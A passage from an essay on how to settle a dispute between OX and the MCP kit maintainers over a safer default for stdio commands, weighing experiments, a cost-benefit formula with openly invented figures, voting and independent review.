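A test can settle a question of fact if both sides accept the method. OX and the maintainers disagree about how much a safer default would help. To measure this, researchers could ask two groups of developers to build the same application, one with the present kit and the other with a kit that has the warning flag, and count how many applications in each group let a stranger change the command. If the groups did equally badly, OX's case for the flag would be much weaker.

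The result would still leave the question of acceptable risk. Let K be what the maintainers spend on a change, n the number of applications that must adapt, k the cost to each, r the number of break-ins the change prevents, and h the average loss from a break-in. The change saves more than it costs when

K + n·k < r·h

For example, if the maintainers spend $200,000 and 10,000 applications each spend $100, the total is $1.2 million. If the change prevents 100 break-ins, it is worthwhile once the average loss per break-in exceeds $12,000. These figures are invented, and nobody has published good estimates for MCP. Even if a hospital and a games company agreed on every number, the hospital might reasonably refuse a risk that the games company would accept.

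The formula adds up costs regardless of who pays them. In the example, maintainers and careful developers would pay the $1.2 million, while most of the savings would go to users of careless developers' products. A careful developer could accept every figure and still object to paying. OX's argument resembles the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's view that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. A few kit maintainers can probably add a warning more cheaply than thousands of developers can learn about the problem separately. But LangFlow's own developers were plainly the people who could fix its missing login most cheaply.

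Voting can settle who has to accept a decision, which is useful when members agree on the facts and a project can't wait. It is a poor way to divide burdens fairly between people who have a vote and people who don't, because it shows only what the voters will tolerate. Some of the W3C members who voted on EME were companies that would have lost a legal right under the EFF's proposal, while most security researchers had no vote. The users of applications built on MCP have no vote on its kits either.

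An independent review can look at facts and costs together if the reviewers have a clear question. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, came close to such a review in May. It concluded that companies cannot fix risks such as agents calling new tools unexpectedly and trusting each other's output by patching only at the "interface or endpoint level", and that the fixes must start with the protocol's design. This supports OX's general approach. But the agency was not judging the dispute over stdio commands, and the maintainers had no duty to respond.

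A reviewer for MCP could begin with Bustan's proposal, because the public summary of the security policy explains why a kit can't protect a client from a malicious server but does not discuss an opt-in flag. The maintainers may have good reasons to reject such a flag. The reviewer could ask for those reasons in writing, have someone run the experiment with developers, and publish a recommendation on who should pay for the change. The maintainers could still refuse, but they would have to disagree publicly with a reviewer who has no commercial interest in the outcome.
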